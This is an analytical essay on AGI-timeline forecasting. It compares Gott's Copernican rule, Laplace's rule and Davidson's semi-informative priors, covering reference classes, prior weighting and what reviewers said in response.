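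Gott's formula follows from one such view, a prior proportional to 1/T for a total duration T. The probability density of finding age t at a random moment in a life of length T is also 1/T. Multiplying the two gives durations longer than t a weight proportional to 1/T², so the chance of exceeding t + m is t/(t + m). Buch objected that the prior weights add up to infinity. Gott replied that the distribution after the observation adds up to 1, and that 1/T is the right prior for someone who knows nothing about the duration. Caves thinks Gott was right about the infinite sum.

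Caves's second objection is stronger. A truly random moment would most likely fall before the thing began or after it ended. The chance of catching it in progress is proportional to its total duration T, so finding it in progress favours long durations by a factor of T, which cancels the 1/T from the random position. This leaves the original prior, with durations shorter than the current age t ruled out. Gott's percentages are correct for someone who finds a thing in progress and doesn't know its age, but without the age that person can't convert them into dates.

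Since we know when AI research began, on Caves's analysis a forecaster should take the distribution over waiting times that seemed reasonable in 1956 and remove the first 70 years. Davidson's method does this and, with a first-trial probability of 1/300, gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Laplace's rule does it too. Its prior gives success on exactly the nth trial a probability of 1/(n(n + 1)), which is close to 1/n² for large n, so removing the early trials leaves approximately Gott's formula. A forecaster can therefore keep the 12.5% estimate despite Caves's objection, but only by accepting a prior that gave AGI even odds of arriving in the first year of research.

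Gott answered in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007) that the extra factor of T belongs in the calculation only when the prior comes from data. His example is a traveller in an unfamiliar town who boards the first tram he sees and finds that it is number 100. With a 1/n prior on the number of trams, there is an even chance that the town has at least 200. Gott accepts that hometowns tend to be large, but he thinks only a person with real statistics on towns should allow for this, not one using the vague prior. Adding the factor to a 1/T prior would leave a weight of 1/T for every T beyond t, and these weights add up to infinity, so they give no forecast. Sevilla and Erdil ran into the same problem when their record contained no events.

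Caves also tried the rule on cases where the answer is known. At a woman's fiftieth birthday party, it gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another case, a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts, and he wakes and sees that 20 minutes have passed. The rule gives a 2/3 chance that at least ten minutes remain, even though he knows that exactly ten remain.

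Gott defends his Copernican rule by arguing that more data can narrow its interval without making the original interval wrong. He applied the rule to himself at age 46.3 and got between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. For Bill Clinton, 127 days into the presidency, it gave between 3 and 4,953 more days. Adding the constitutional term limit and the records of earlier presidents narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796 days, and Clinton served 2,795 more.

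Gott also has a track record. Of 44 plays and musicals running in New York on the day his 1993 paper appeared, 40 had closed by the time of the 2007 paper, all within their 95% limits. Of the 313 world leaders in power that day, the rule's predictions were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided. When Caves proposed a test on the 24 dogs owned by members of his department, Gott expected at least 22 successes, but warned against picking out the youngest or oldest dogs, which are special by definition.

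The tests average over old and young cases on an arbitrary date, and Caves agrees that the percentages hold when the age is unknown. But the tests don't show that the rule works when the age is known, as with a puppy or a 70-year-old research field.

Gott would not use his rule to predict the length of a marriage at the wedding, because the guests are there to see it begin. Davidson gives a similar example against Laplace's rule, in which someone sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month, although most buildings last far longer. He allows that such a guess becomes reasonable once something has greatly outlasted expectations. Whether AI research has done so again depends on the prior. With a prior of 1/300 for the first year, it takes another 369 years from the end of 2026 for the probability of AGI to reach 50%, compared with another 70 under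 Gott's rule.

### Random moments and random observers

A further difficulty, as with the wedding guests, is that people are not spread evenly over the life of the thing they observe. If the number of people asking when AGI will arrive grows along with the field, most of them live near the end of the wait. At 11% growth a year the field doubles in 6.6 years, so after a long period of growth, half of everyone who ever asks does so in the last 6.6 years before AGI. If we replace Gott's random moment with a random observer, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 12.5% to about 65%.

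This is the counterpart of treating every researcher-year as a trial, which Davidson rejected. Both have the odd result that the forecast stays at 65% however long the field has failed. An observer in 1976 who assumed the same growth would have given AGI even odds of arriving before 1983. A defender can reply that the forecast is meant to be right for most people, not in most years. If growth continues until AGI arrives, half of all the people who ever predict AGI within 6.6 years will be correct, even though the prediction fails in every earlier year.

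But the reply assumes that the field keeps growing until the end. If it levels off first, the observers are again spread more evenly over time, and the typical one has much longer to wait. Caves's second objection also applies. A longer wait contains more observers, so a person picked at random from all possible histories is more likely to belong to a long one, and this cancels the inference that the end is near. Also, anyone who knows the date and the size of the field is not in the position of an observer picked at random.

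## Reference classes, the choice of prior and the outside reviews

As of the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is about 12% under both Laplace's rule and Gott's argument, but 2.6% under Davidson's rule for calendar years. The gap comes from Davidson's first-trial probability of 1/300, which represents how hard AGI should have looked in 1956. Nobody can measure that, so he estimated it by comparing AGI with four reference classes. He says he chose them because he could get numbers from them, not because they are the most relevant, and he calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak.

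### Where 1/300 comes from

The class Davidson trusts most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is trying to build. He lists eleven successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, the summary that accompanied the full text, he notes that nobody knew of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 there was an atom bomb.

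With one virtual success, a median of 75 years corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/76, which gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, as judged from the end of 2020. (The forecasts below are also made from that date.) Because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed, Davidson lowers the chance of AGI within a century of effort to 25%. This gives the first-trial probability of 1/300 and a 4.2% chance by 2036. The discount from 10% to 4.2% is a judgment, since he leaves counting how often fields achieve their central aims to future research. From the same class he also takes an optimistic estimate of 1/50, or about even odds within 50 years, and a floor of 1/3000, or a 3% chance within a century.

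Other technologies that scientists are now trying to develop provide a check on this optimism. If AGI deserves a decent chance because a field is working on it, so do they. Davidson supposes that there are ten such transformative technologies and that the expected number to arrive in ten years is below 0.5, and concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/100. If the expected number is below 0.25, the limit is 1/300.

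These limits are roughly right if each technology has failed for as long as AI had by 2020. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the expected number of arrivals among the ten technologies in ten years is then 100/(N + 73), which is below 0.5 when N exceeds 127 and below 0.25 when N exceeds 327. With twenty technologies instead of ten, the looser limit would also be 1/327. Davidson gives very little weight to the exact figures.

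Transformative technologies of the past give another upper limit. AGI would transform work and society, so its chance of arriving in a given year can't exceed the chance that some transformative technology arrives. Davidson counts two so far, the Neolithic and Industrial revolutions. Two in 10,000 years is 1 in 5,000 a year, but he assumes the chance is proportional to the technological progress made in a year, which raises it for modern times. His estimates for 1957 run from 1/40 to 1/130. The limit is 1/130 in the full report and 1/100 in the summary. Counting only the Industrial Revolution would halve these estimates. Davidson also concedes that there may be no past development with an impact comparable to AGI's.

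Davidson's last reference class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in the next year of research. Using this as the first-trial probability gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thinks this class is the least informative, despite having the best data, because he doubts that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. In his review, Joseph Halpern gave the data more weight as evidence of how often breakthroughs happen, but added that the rate depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough.

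Davidson did not combine the four with a formula. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, "perhaps higher". He thinks others could reasonably differ from his figures by a factor of three or more in either direction.

### The classes the reviewers proposed

The reviewers suggested other reference classes, which Davidson lists without working out what they imply. One is the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, such as computers (Babbage to Turing) and flight (the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). About a century separates Babbage's designs from Turing's work. Treating that as the median wait gives a first-trial probability of about 1/100 and an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036. Flight took more than two thousand years, which gives a first-trial probability of less than 1/2000 and a chance of under 0.8%. Two examples from the same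 class therefore give chances of AGI by 2036 that differ by more than a factor of ten. The start date would also have to be earlier, since people had the idea of a thinking machine long before 1956.

Another suggested reference class was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only the last has happened. Davidson addresses a similar worry, that his method would give too high a chance to the philosopher's stone or the coming of the Messiah. He replies that these goals call for different inputs to the method, because no serious scientific field has them as a central aim, people have failed at some of them for far longer, and there is more reason to think them impossible. Human beings, by contrast, show that general intelligence can exist. This is a fair reason to treat AGI differently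 from soothsaying, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in 1900 distinguish flying to the moon from the other ambitions.

The reviewers also mentioned hard business problems, the automation of 90% of today's jobs, and a milestone in the size of the world economy. The last two would require extrapolating a trend instead of estimating how often projects succeed.

### How much the prior decides

The table gives the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, treating each calendar year from 1956 as a trial. In the last column, the prior includes a 20% probability that AGI is impossible.

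| First-trial probability | One virtual success | Half a virtual success | One virtual success, 20% on impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 6.4% | 6.3% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.2% |

Moving down a column changes the forecast by a factor of six to eight. Halving the virtual successes changes it by at most about a third, and lowers it by only 0.6 percentage points at a first-trial probability of 1/300. Even these figures overstate the effect of halving, because a forecaster who changes the virtual successes should reconsider the first-trial probability too. If the chance of AGI in the first century should be about 50%, the first-trial probability must be roughly 1/100 with one virtual success and 1/70 with half of one. Halving the virtual successes then lowers the forecast from 8.9% to about 7.3%, rather than to the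 6.4% that results from keeping 1/100.

The number of virtual successes matters more over longer periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, halving the number lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, halving it raises the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years of effort from 3% to 12%.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together, connected the number of virtual successes with the reference classes. If AGI clearly belonged to one class whose members were about equally hard, a forecaster could be confident of its difficulty and should use many virtual successes, so that failures would barely move the estimate. AGI is loosely linked to several classes that imply different difficulties, which favours using few virtual successes. Davidson's range of 0.5 to 1 rests mainly on which updates look reasonable to him.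 With a first-trial probability of 1/100, fifty failures lower the estimate to 1/150 with one virtual success but to 1/600 with a tenth of one, and he finds the second drop much too large.

### Weighting several priors

Someone who can't choose between priors can give each a weight and average the forecasts, but the weights must change as failures accumulate. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to two priors, with first-trial probabilities of 1/10 and 1/100. With one virtual success, the chance of 64 years without AGI is 9/73 (12%) under the first prior and 99/163 (61%) under the second. Multiplying the initial weights by these chances and rescaling gives new weights of 17% and 83%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 10%, compared with 13% if the weights stay equal.

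Davidson at first thought this step was optional but found that skipping it leads to contradictions. In his example, a button either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and Alex gives each possibility a weight of one half. If Alex never changes the weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of a sound, so he puts the chance of three silent presses at 0.75³, or 42%. But he also thinks there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. Someone could exploit this inconsistency by offering him bets.

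The possibility that AGI can't be built is included in the same way, as a prior under which every trial fails. Each year without AGI increases this prior's weight, because it gives failure a probability of 1. If the weight starts at 20%, it rises to 23% by 2020 when the alternative is a first-trial probability of 1/300, but to 67% when the alternative is 1/10. Davidson considers the rise to 67% implausibly large and a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

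Laplace's rule fares much worse, because it gives only a 1/65 chance of 64 failures in a row. A forecaster who starts with 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule should therefore be 94% sure by the end of 2020 that AGI is impossible. Putting that weight on impossibility lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 1.1%. This is below the 1.2% that a first-trial probability of 1/1000 gives with the same weight on impossibility, even though Laplace's rule starts out far more optimistic.

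If the priors being mixed all use the same definition of a trial, the mixture still assumes that the trials are exchangeable. A weighted average of priors over p is another prior over p, and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible only puts some of the probability at p = 0.

### Would another family of distributions matter?

Davidson claims that using another family of distributions would change his result by less than a factor of two. One can test this by keeping his 25% chance of AGI in the first century but making the yearly chance rise in proportion to the time already spent, instead of falling with each failure. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 6.4%, compared with his 4.2%, so his claim holds even under this fairly drastic change to the distribution's shape.

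It holds because the 25% stays fixed, which is the number in dispute. For the most trusted reference class, Davidson's own floor of a 3% chance within a century gives 0.5% by 2036, while his optimistic estimate gives 12%. That is more than a twentyfold difference within the same family of distributions. His defence that the inputs drive the results therefore addresses objections to the mathematics but not doubts about the inputs.

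The same distinction helps with the forum objection that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial". Davidson can do without one by estimating how likely AGI was within 50 or 100 years of effort and working back to the first-trial probability, which then serves only to identify a curve. A forecaster who finds it meaningless to ask how likely AGI was in 1957 may still have a view about how likely it was within a century. However, this reply doesn't justify the early part of the curve, and it makes the forecast depend on a guess about a century of research that isn't over yet.

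### What the reviewers said about the estimate

Halpern reviewed a draft with a central estimate of about 7% and a range from 1% to 17%. The published figures are 8% and 1% to 18%. He called it the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive. He wrote that if the goal was a single estimate, this one was "probably as reasonable as any other". He also said he wouldn't bet money on the conclusions. Apart from his worries about change over time, his main objection was to the goal of producing a single estimate.

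Halpern argued that a single probability doesn't show how much is known. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both have a 1/2 probability of landing heads. Davidson's kind of prior distinguishes them over several tosses. With a uniform prior, the unknown coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads twice in two tosses, while the fair coin has a 1/4 chance. But averaging over the possibilities to get one figure for 2036 loses this difference, which Halpern thinks should affect what people do.

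Halpern would keep a set of probability distributions, give each a weight, and update the weights with evidence, much as Davidson does. Davidson's average suits a person who maximises expected utility, but Halpern prefers to minimise weighted expected regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one. To score an action, one multiplies its expected regret under each distribution by that distribution's weight and takes the largest result. The best action is the one with the lowest score.

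Davidson replied with an example in which the two rules disagree. Someone must decide whether to invest in AI safety research, with these payoffs:

| | AGI is near | AGI is far |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 3 | 0 |
| Don't invest | 1 | 1 |

Of five equally weighted distributions, four imply that AGI is far away and one implies that it is near. The expected utility of investing is 3/5 and that of not investing is 1, so a person who maximises expected utility doesn't invest. The regret from investing is at most 1, if AGI is far away, while the regret from not investing is 2 if AGI is near. Halpern's rule therefore recommends investing.

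The example also shows a problem with Halpern's rule, which is that its advice depends on how finely one divides the sceptical view. The four distributions that put AGI far away agree on everything relevant to the decision. If one replaces them with a single distribution that has four times the weight, the weighted regret from not investing falls to half a unit, while the weighted regret from investing is 1, so the rule now recommends against investing. Expected utility gives the same answer either way.

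Davidson accepted that averaging was a substantive choice but said he wanted to start with the simplest version. Comparing decision rules, he said, would require a list of possible actions and their value for each arrival date, which would have made the project much more ambitious. Even for someone who maximises expected utility, the decision can change within his range of probabilities. If "near" means by 2036 and the other payoffs stay the same, investing is worthwhile at his central 8% only if the payoff when AGI is near exceeds 12.5. That threshold falls to 5.6 at 18% and rises to 100 at 1%.

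Halpern also suspected that ten clever people would think of relevant factors Davidson had missed, and asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on his range. Davidson agreed that the report probably omits some considerations and described it as one perspective on when AGI will arrive.

Robin Hanson, in his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), raised a problem with the report's presentation. He wrote that an ideal mathematical paper states its assumptions and conclusions at the start, so readers who trust the authors can skip the rest. In less ideal papers, the key assumptions are scattered and readers have to dig for them. The published report does give its four inputs and their central values in the opening summary, but the full argument that the choice of distribution hardly matters is in the twelfth appendix.

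### How much weight the forecast received

Karnofsky later included Davidson's report in a summary of the evidence on AI timelines. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked him to explain how he derived his forecasts from his sources, for example by stating how much weight he gave each source. It also noted that six of the nine pieces he linked were Open Philanthropy analyses, though it judged that his selection struck a good balance between being representative and being brief.

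The weights matter because the sources disagree. Davidson's central estimate is a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, so someone who relied on it alone would not expect AGI this century. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, pointed to a much earlier date. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* remembered Cotra's median as about 30 years away and Davidson's as significantly later.

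The same commenter, who claimed some knowledge beyond the public record, doubted that such beliefs had much effect on Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research. The commenter said Open Philanthropy published the reports to advance the wider discussion. Another comment described expert review as a slow "last mile" before publication of such reports. These comments are recollections and don't establish how much Karnofsky or anyone else relied on the 8%.

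Davidson advised readers to give his figure less weight the more they trust other evidence. He listed expert surveys and Cotra's report as reasons to revise it upwards, and the gap between 2021's AI systems and AGI as a reason to revise it downwards for the next few years. He left the size of the upward revision to the reader, but calculated that ruling out AGI until the end of 2028 would roughly halve the chance of AGI by 2036.
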